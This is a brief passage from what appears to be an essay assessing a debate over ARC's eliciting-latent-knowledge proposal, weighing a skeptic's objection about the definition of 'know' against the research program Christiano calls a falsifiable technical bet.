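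The skeptic seems to have the stronger case about the definition, and the other side about the research. The exact parts of the proposal deal with whether explanations exist and how to find them. The step from an explanation to a claim about the diamond is inexact. Christiano now describes ARC's program as "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". If the bet fails, people will learn that they can't find the explanations, but not whether "know" means what the criterion implies. If it succeeds, they could compare what the criterion implies about real networks with their own judgments, and look for the counterexample that Kumar thought impossible.
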